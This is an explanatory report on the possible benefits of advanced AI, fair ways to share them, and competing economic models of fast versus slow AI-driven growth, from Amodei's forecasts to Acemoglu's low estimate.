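# The potential benefits of advanced AI, how they could be shared fairly, and what extinction would forfeit

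## The promised benefits and the argument for sharing them

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at least as well as human experts. Its supporters expect it to end extreme poverty, make medical progress much faster, provide cheap clean energy, and strengthen human minds. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether these benefits will come and whether most people would get any of them. They also disagree about how much danger the benefits justify, since some researchers think the same technology could cause human extinction.

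AI in late 2026 has gone some way towards that definition. Within a few years, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), it moved from making predictions to generating content and then to carrying out complex tasks on its own. A few companies in a few countries control the most capable models and the chips and data centres that run them, but use has spread much more widely. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch. Observers dispute whether the best systems already count as advanced AI, but most of the promised benefits lie ahead either way. The gains the Bank already reports in public services come largely from predictive algorithms, such as those that improve weather forecasts for farmers, rather than from the newer systems that prompt the boldest predictions about AI.

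### Where the four benefits start from

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026, on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing power. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page gives 826 million for the same year and line. Older counts are not directly comparable because the Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the total without anyone becoming poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025). On the current line, around 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, and most of the fall since then came from growth in East and South Asia. But the poverty rate has not changed since 2019, and the Bank projects that more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today unless growth per head picks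 up. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. It is not obvious that either problem is caused by a lack of intelligence.

The usual baseline for medical benefits is the number of people who die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 a day. United Nations data in INED's *All countries* table give a world population of 8.3 billion and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 175,000 deaths a day. Bostrom hopes for cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. His figure covers deaths from every cause, including accidents, so it is an upper limit on the deaths medicine could prevent rather than a forecast.

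The promise of clean energy is both more power for people who lack it and less carbon dioxide from everyone else, so it needs two baselines. The World Bank (2026), with four other agencies, counted 655 million people without electricity in 2024, over 560 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. About 89 million people gained access that year, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because population growth absorbed most of the gain, as SEforALL (2026), which promotes universal energy access, pointed out. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 at a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. In a separate estimate, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil emissions for 2026, a drop of 0.4 per cent. It attributes the drop partly to solar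 and wind power and partly to the Iran conflict, so the decline may not last.

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's ability to think, learn or remember through outside tools, training, drugs, devices or genetic selection. The term covers both a pupil with an AI tutor and a patient with a brain implant, so it has no single numerical baseline. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Ariel Conn (2018) writes that people who profit from AI will probably have better health care, longer lives and "various forms of intelligence enhancement."

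### The argument and its four premises

The case for expecting a lasting improvement in human welfare needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI will greatly raise what people can know and produce.
2. The gains will reach the people who have least.
3. The gains will last.
4. Humanity will survive.

If all four premises hold, global welfare will be permanently higher than it would have been without advanced AI. The argument fails entirely if there is no new knowledge and production to share, or if nobody survives to share it. If the gains don't reach the poor, welfare may still rise, but by much less. If the gains don't last, the improvement is temporary.

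Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defends the premise about knowledge and production and expects large gains soon. Economists who expect slow and limited gains reject the premise, or at least the word "greatly". They point to bottlenecks, which are slow steps or scarce inputs that hold back a whole process however fast its other steps become. A drug trial, for example, still has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

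Other critics accept that AI could produce these benefits but doubt that they would reach poor people. The World Bank is optimistic, but it says AI works best where there is reliable infrastructure, good schooling, strong institutions and data in local languages, and developing countries often lack all of these. Electricity is a discouraging precedent, because a technology can arrive in a country without reaching its poorest homes. The Bank estimates that electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries, and long after that, hundreds of millions of people still live without it.

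Fewer writers dispute the premise that the gains will last, though the poverty figures give some reason to. The World Bank estimates that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day and warns that a single shock could push most of them back into poverty. AI could also entrench existing power, according to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher whom Conn quotes. He expects early access to superior decision-making tools to make the rich super-rich and help dictators stay in office. He argues that longer lives would make this worse because death is one of the main ways power changes hands, which implies that a medical benefit could help lock in an unequal distribution of all the others.

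Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the sharpest critics of the survival premise. They think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a global ban on developing it. They agree that AI will be powerful, and their fear depends on it. This makes the four premises awkward to hold together, because a more capable system could do more for medicine or energy but also more damage if its makers lost control of it. A sceptic who thinks AI will achieve little has less reason to fear extinction from it. Bostrom replies that survival without advanced AI isn't certain either, since AI might help to prevent wars or counter new bioweapons. Under his model of when to launch superintelligence, considerable risk is acceptable for the sake of people now alive.

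### Why the division of the gains affects their total value

The same total gain from AI can do more or less for people's welfare depending on who receives it, so sharing is a question of welfare as well as justice. Economists explain this by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional dollar does less for a person than the one before. A poor family spends an extra dollar on food, while a rich one may not notice it.

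A common way to make this exact is to set a person's welfare equal to the natural logarithm of their yearly income, u(c) = ln c. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, 1/c, which is 1/2,000 for someone on $2,000 a year and 1/75,000 for someone on $75,000. A dollar is therefore worth 37.5 times as much to the poorer person. An income of $2,000 a year is about $5.50 a day, well above the extreme poverty line but below the $8.30 a day under which nearly half of humanity lives. For someone at the extreme poverty line, about $1,095 a year, a dollar is worth 68 times as much as it is to the person on $75,000.

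Suppose AI adds $10,000 to the income of the person on $75,000, a rise of about 13 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, equal percentage rises are worth the same to everyone, so $267 would do as much good for the person on $2,000. A scheme to share the gain could therefore lose 97 per cent of it along the way and still do as much good as leaving it all with the richer person.

Under the logarithmic rule, if AI raised every income in the world by 13 per cent, rich and poor would gain equally in welfare, although the gap between them in dollars would widen. The rule therefore gives no reason to object to growth that raises all incomes in proportion, but it does give a reason to object when the incomes of the poor grow more slowly than those of the rich.

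The calculation assumes a particular curve for how the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If the value fell with the square of income, the ratio of 37.5 would become about 1,400. If it did not fall at all, the ratio would be 1, and how the gains were divided would make no difference to their total value. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same curve and that different people's welfare can be compared on one scale, which some economists reject. It measures incomes by what they buy and leaves out whatever money does not capture, such as freedom or company. The ratio strictly applies to a single dollar. For a gift of $1,000 it drops to about 31, because the poorer person becomes less poor while receiving it. The calculation also assumes the size of the gain is fixed. If heavy sharing discouraged people from producing it, the loss would count against the scheme, though on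 these numbers it would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of sharing.

Bostrom cites Hall and Jones (2007), who point out that as societies grow richer, the marginal utility of consumption falls rapidly while extra years of life keep their high value. A cure for a disease is therefore worth a great deal to rich and poor alike. People who already have plenty also have less reason to accept a risk of extinction for the sake of more consumption, since they would gain little from it.

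### Three standards of fairness

A distribution can be judged by the total welfare it produces, but people who say that the benefits of AI should be "shared fairly" often have another standard in mind. Under *equality*, an outcome is better when the gaps between people are smaller. Under *priority to the worst off*, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Under *enough for everyone*, which philosophers call sufficiency, people should reach some adequate level, and gaps above that level don't matter.

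Under all of these standards, the poorest should not be left with nothing, and the standards are easy to confuse. The table shows how they differ in a world of three people. It gives each person's yearly income, in thousands of dollars, under three possible outcomes, and an income of 10 counts as enough.

| Outcome | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total | People with enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
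| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 20 | 37 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 11 | 30 | 44 | 2 |

Equality favours A, where everyone has the same amount. Priority to the worst off favours B, where the poorest person has more than in A or C. The principle that everyone should have enough favours C, if it is judged by how many people reach that level. C also has the highest total income.

All three people are better off in B than in A, so an egalitarian who picks A prefers an outcome that is worse for everybody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Anyone who picks C leaves one person on 3 to raise another from 9 to 11. A defender of sufficiency can avoid that by measuring how far people fall short of the line instead of counting how many do. The combined shortfall is 3 in B and 7 in C, so B is better by that measure. The World Bank publishes both a count of people below each poverty line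 and a "Prosperity Gap" that measures the average shortfall from $28 a day.

The logarithmic sum of welfare also favours B, but for a different reason: an extra dollar does more good for someone who has less (diminishing marginal utility). Priority to the worst off adds the moral claim that even an equal improvement in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

### How shared benefit became a stated aim

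AI researchers and companies began talking about sharing the gains from AI well before those gains existed. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought leaders from universities and industry together at Asilomar. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts how the organisers had collected existing views on managing AI and condensed them into draft principles. Two of the resulting 23 principles concern distribution. The Shared Benefit Principle is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the Shared Prosperity Principle is that the economic gains should go to all of humanity. The psychologist Joshua Greene defended the first to Conn because of its timing, since people were agreeing that the technology is not a private good before anyone knew who would own it. The philosopher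 Patrick Lin was more doubtful, because he thought the principle implicitly adopts consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, which could license severe harm to a few people for the benefit of many. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, wanted it to add that benefits should not depend on what a person or country can afford. Bill Hibbard argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that both principles could be satisfied even if people who lost their jobs received only subsistence payments while others became enormously wealthy. His objection seems right as far as the wording goes, since "as many people as possible" doesn't specify how much each person should benefit.

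OpenAI's charter states a similar aim. In it, the company promises to use any influence it has over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all, and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June adds "universal prosperity", a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. That is close to the standard of enough for everyone, with "enough" set very high. Neither the Asilomar principles nor the charter's promise of broadly distributed benefits specifies an amount or who should receive it first. Proposals such as the windfall clause, a company's advance pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits, are meant to fill that gap.

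## The case for large and rapid benefits

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known argument that AI will bring large gains soon. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and his company, Anthropic, sells AI models and benefits when people expect a lot from them. He writes that AI companies praising their own technology can come across as propagandists, and he calls his predictions guesses, though he hopes they are educated ones. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the dangers, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as still optimistic that people would get through the transition. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

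### What the argument assumes

The essay starts from a system that Amodei calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to engineering to writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a higher bar than the one for advanced AI, so advanced AI could arrive some time before his forecasts begin to apply. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but said it might take much longer.

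He rejects the view that superior intelligence would then transform the world within days, because experiments and factories take time however clever the people running them are. He also rejects the opposite view, that extra intelligence would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve faster.

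His own approach is to ask about the returns to intelligence for each task, meaning how much faster or better the work gets done when more thinking goes into it and everything else stays the same. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from more ideas, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
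- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a vastly better computer would extend the forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

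He expects all of these except physical laws to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or help build the accelerator that supplies the missing data. This makes the forecast hard to check early, because slow progress in the first few years would also fit it.

### Why biology might move ten times faster

Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a more limited kind of AI than he is.

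The argument depends on Amodei's view that a tiny number of discoveries drive most progress. These are chiefly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that about one such discovery is made each year and that together they arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology, but he offers no count to support either figure. He says the rate of these discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented and creative researchers, and he gives three reasons.

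His first reason is that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. But success also brings money and good students, so repeat winners may owe something to resources. His second reason is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. This seems the best of the three reasons, because the delay came from lacking an idea. It would be stronger with an estimate of how many other delays had the same cause. His third reason is that successful projects are often small or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than funding.

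Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Some experiments have to follow others, and running more copies of the AI doesn't make each experiment faster.

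Amodei's tenfold speedup also depends on his claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. Suppose instead that those discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. Progress as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 5.5, and a decade yields 55 years' worth instead of 100.

That includes clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to show any effect. When something works very well, approval is much quicker, and he cites the nine months it took for mRNA vaccines against COVID. He therefore assumes a good drug would take about a year from start to finish, though only clinical evidence can show whether he is right.

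### What he expects

The table gives the main predictions in the essay, with the reservations that go with them.

| Area | Expectation | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving resistant strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95 per cent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
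| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing patients | Diseases that affect cells all over the body may hold out longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | It may be impossible to confirm within ten years |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
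| Everyday mental function | Better focus and mood, and probably better cognitive abilities across the board | Depends on drugs and techniques that nobody has found yet |
| Food | Perhaps a second Green Revolution, with higher yields and more efficient supply chains | No figure |
| Climate | Better clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, which make cutting emissions much cheaper | Social obstacles remain, and there is no figure |

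Amodei's cancer prediction is one of the few that can be checked against its own premises. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and concludes that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, deaths rates would fall by 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over 100, and the 95 per cent cut he predicts would take nearly 150. His prediction therefore requires either more than a tenfold speed-up or a faster trend than the one he starts from.

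The prediction about lifespan also extends a trend, but less convincingly. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would take it to 150. But the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and the next would require slowing ageing. Amodei accepts that the two are biologically different but still relies on the trend continuing. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts suggest that humans could live longer, but they give little indication of whether that could happen within a decade.

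Other heads of AI companies make broader claims. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This implies that a lack of intelligence is the main limit on progress in every field, whereas Amodei thinks the main limit varies from task to task. Sam Altman of OpenAI focuses more on cost, and expects both intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s.

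### Poverty and the "dream scenario"

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent cures, because economies are very complex and full of human constraints, particularly corruption and weak institutions. He doubts that an AI could plan an economy centrally, and doesn't think governments should let it try.

He is more hopeful about delivering medicine to poor countries, because health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. Some advances would also make delivery easier, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, which is simpler to distribute than a drug that patients need each time they fall ill. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

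His "dream scenario" for incomes is that developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year. He says explicitly that this is a goal, not what will happen by default. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technologies. He has a precedent for the first half, since several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. To support the second, he points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity, but he gives no example of a technology that added 10 percentage points to a country's growth.

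Amodei says that 20 per cent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 per person. At that growth rate, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If China's income is roughly $13,000 per head, the region would need slightly more than ten years to match it.

The 20 per cent growth rate is for the whole economy, so population growth would slow the rise in income per head. If the population grew by 2.5 per cent a year, income per head would rise by about 17 per cent a year and reach only $9,700 after ten years. Catching up with China's present level would then take about 12 years. If the economy grew at the East Asian rate of 10 per cent, catching up would take nearly 20 years even with a constant population.

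Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current income of the United States, about $75,000 per head. Ten years of 20 per cent annual growth multiplies income by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 per head to reach $75,000. China is already close to that starting point, but many developing countries are much poorer.

Even so, a rise from $2,000 to $9,700 per head in a decade would be unprecedented for any region. The timetable is too short on this arithmetic, but whether growth of 20 per cent is possible at all matters more.

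### How growth could accelerate

Some economists have built models in which quite ordinary assumptions lead to growth this fast or faster. In these models, investment can add machines to an economy but not people, so as machines accumulate, there are fewer workers to run each one, and each new machine adds less output than the one before. If AI could do the work of people, investment could add labour too, and these diminishing returns would disappear.

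The simplest version is in a review of the field by Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025. When machines can do every job that people do, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. Since machines can build machines, A is also the number of new machines that one machine can make in a year. If people invest a share s of output, the stock of machines eventually grows at a rate of about sA, minus wear and tear. With A at 0.5 and s at 0.4, for example, it grows by 20 per cent a year before wear. If technology improves as well, A rises and growth keeps getting faster. Wages make up a shrinking share of income along the way, which matters a great deal for who gains.

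Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add research to the picture. They ask whether AI could cause "explosive growth", meaning that world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 per cent. At that rate the world economy would double in less than three years. One of their models has two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, K again stands for machines, including those that run AI workers, and I is the amount invested in research. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent β measures how much output rises with the stock of machines, λ measures how well extra research effort pays off, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

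λ/φ + β > 1

To see why, suppose the economy doubles everything it can invest in. With β equal to 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much output. Twice as much research also improves technology, by an amount that depends on λ/φ. A widely used estimate of this ratio for the American economy is about 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent. Doubling inputs therefore multiplies output by 2.5, and the surplus funds an even larger round of investment. The condition holds for any β above 0.68, so the result holds even if extra machines are somewhat less useful than assumed here.

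Accelerating growth can still take a long time to become fast, however. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for this model, the yearly increase in output is proportional to Y^c, where Y is output and c is greater than 1. If c is 1.3, for illustration, an economy that starts at 3 per cent growth takes 100 years to reach 30 per cent, while one that starts at 10 per cent takes about 22. Without a large initial boost to growth, most people now alive would not live to see the explosion.

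A second model of theirs could supply the push. It assumes no technological progress and asks only how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30 per cent a year. The answer is

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the share of output that people save and invest. From one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and the price of computer chips in 2023, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. The condition then requires a saving rate of only 20 per cent, which is normal for rich countries.

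The result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is at the higher end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, each AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The calculation also leaves out robots, and adding one $100,000 industrial robot to each AI worker would push the required saving rate above 80 per cent. But the required rate would fall as computing gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the cost of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring it to a sixteenth of its current level after a decade.

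Investment cannot create more land, so natural resources are a common objection to models like these. Trammell and Korinek accept that land slows growth but calculate that the effect need not be large. If land receives 5 per cent of national income and machines can do everything else, technological progress of 1 per cent a year would support economic growth of 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent under today's division of income between capital and labour.

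Newer models relax some of the assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and workers may complement each other at first, but accumulating data lets machines gradually take over more tasks, and runaway growth is still possible. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the central condition is that the income earned by machines and AI generates enough saving to pay for the next round of automation. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, lets users trace how investment in computing leads AI to take over tasks, which raises output and funds further investment. It leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that a benevolent planner makes every investment decision, so it is better for comparing assumptions than for forecasting.

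### AI that improves AI

Full automation of production would require robots as well as software. Automating research first, particularly AI research, would be a shorter route to fast growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it again. Limited computing power for experiments or limited training data could slow the process.

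For research in general, the feedback loop looks too weak to sustain itself. At the estimated ratio of 0.32, doubling research effort raises technology by about 25 per cent. The economy then has 25 per cent more to spend on research, which produces a smaller improvement, and the effect fades. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might not produce explosive growth. But they report evidence that the ratio is much higher in the fields that matter most to AI, at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. When the ratio is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. They warn that research may also need information from the wider economy, in which case even a very large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for it.

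*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research together. In its model, growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress in one field speeds up research in others, as when better chips help software research, and higher output provides more research funding. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it.

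Even people who take the idea seriously are uncertain about the thresholds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. All three figures are judgements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. The weaker claim is that AI progress might keep accelerating without any extra people or computing power from outside. The much stronger one is that AI capabilities might go to infinity in finite time.

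Amodei expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine, because the other limiting factors he identifies will still apply. His argument about medicine therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

### Growth when AI does only part of the work

The most dramatic models also don't quite describe the system in his essay. Powerful AI has no body, and Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. A formula for partial automation fits that situation better. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that machines can do some tasks in almost unlimited quantity, that people still have to do a fraction f of them, and that everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

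f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the bottleneck. Estimates for how easily machines replace workers in the United States correspond to values between about −0.1 and −1.2.

| Share of tasks left to people | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |
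| 25 per cent | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 50 per cent | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |

If people still had to do half of all tasks and ρ were −1, output would rise fourfold. That is growth of about 15 per cent a year if the change takes ten years, but less than 5 per cent if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, since nobody knows what share of tasks would be automated or how long the change would take.

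They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because the economic and military rewards would be so large, but they advise against high confidence either way. Economists who expect slower gains mostly accept the math, but dispute how many tasks AI will take over and how much the remaining tasks will limit overall growth.

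## The case for slow and limited benefits

AI could become excellent at most of what people do and still change the economy slowly, because bottlenecks would remain in the rest. Economists who take this view expect real gains from AI, but they expect them to build up over decades and to stay well short of the 20 per cent annual growth that Amodei hopes for in poor countries.

### How a slow step limits a whole process

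Suppose a project needs ten months of analysis followed by ten months of testing. AI then makes the analysis ten times faster, so it takes one month. The project now takes 11 months instead of 20, which is only 1.8 times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten months of analysis and ten months of testing, and AI speeds up only the analysis. Even if the analysis took no time, the testing would still take ten months, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI sped up 90 per cent of the work tenfold, the whole project would go 5.3 times as fast.

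The 5.5-fold speed-up calculated for biology applies only if the fast and slow halves are separate lines of discovery. If everything from the fast half had to pass through the slow half, the speed-up would be 1.8-fold. Medicine has both kinds of discovery. A new way to sequence genes is useful by itself, but a new drug has to go through a clinical trial.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They treat production as a set of necessary tasks, each of which either machines or people can do. Doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another, so the tasks in short supply, or "weak links", limit total output.

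How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, output stays finite. Suppose machines could suddenly do, in unlimited quantity, tasks that account for a share v of GDP. Output would then rise by a factor of

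(1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 per cent. They also assume that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of that work would raise GDP by 19 per cent, which they round down to 18.

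That looks very little for a machine that can do every office job, partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed and assumes the office workers do nothing new. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, the labour available for those jobs would double and the gain would be about 48 per cent. The choice of σ matters even more. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple even if nobody moved.

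History gives the theory some support. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but he notes that its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never automated another task, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Weak links soon limited the gains from improving machines at tasks they already did, and most growth came from automating more tasks.

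The measurement behind this is shaky, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate two futures. In the slow one, machines keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without acceleration. In the fast one, every machine improves as quickly as machines have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need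 people. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the usual American rate, so it describes a rather different economy from the real one.

The slow future isn't one of permanent stagnation either. Growth in it approaches

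Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 per cent a year, and Φ measures how strongly new ideas, better machines and higher output reinforce one another. With Φ at 0.95, growth heads towards 19 per cent a year, but takes a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.90, it would head for 9 per cent. Above 1, growth explodes, and in the fast future Φ is 2.06. The slow future is therefore close to the threshold, and its first few decades are much more robust than its eventual growth rate.

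Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones argues that making something requires every link in the chain to hold, while breaking one link can be enough to do serious harm. A system with superhuman programming skills might add little to GDP but still help a criminal hack into the financial system or a virology lab.

### Acemoglu's estimate and later ones

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast for the next ten years. He circulated it as a working paper in 2024 and published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). His method is a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If flour makes up 5 per cent of a bakery's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu treats the economy as a very large bakery:

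4.6 per cent of tasks affected × 14.4 per cent average cost saving ≈ 0.66 per cent

The first number is the share of tasks, weighted by value, that Acemoglu expects AI to affect within ten years. The result is the total rise in productivity over the decade, which works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts American productivity growth since 1947 at about 2 per cent a year, and Acemoglu's forecast for GDP at an extra 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the ten years.

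Both inputs came from early evidence. The share of tasks is low because Acemoglu judged that most tasks exposed to AI were either of little value or too hard for AI to do reliably yet. That judgement is now more outdated than his method, since AI systems can do much longer and harder tasks than they could in early 2024. The cost saving relied on studies of the first generation of tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that most studies of AI and productivity still concern chatbots and programs that complete a line of code, with little systematic evidence on newer systems that carry out whole tasks.

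The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel challenged Acemoglu's choice of data soon after the working paper came out. Starting from estimates of what GPT-4 could do with supporting software, they varied the share of tasks that AI could do profitably and the speed of adoption. Jones and Tonetti cite their result as 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. To reach that figure with his cost saving of 14.4 per cent, AI would have to affect nearly half of all tasks within the decade, or a quarter if the saving were twice as large.

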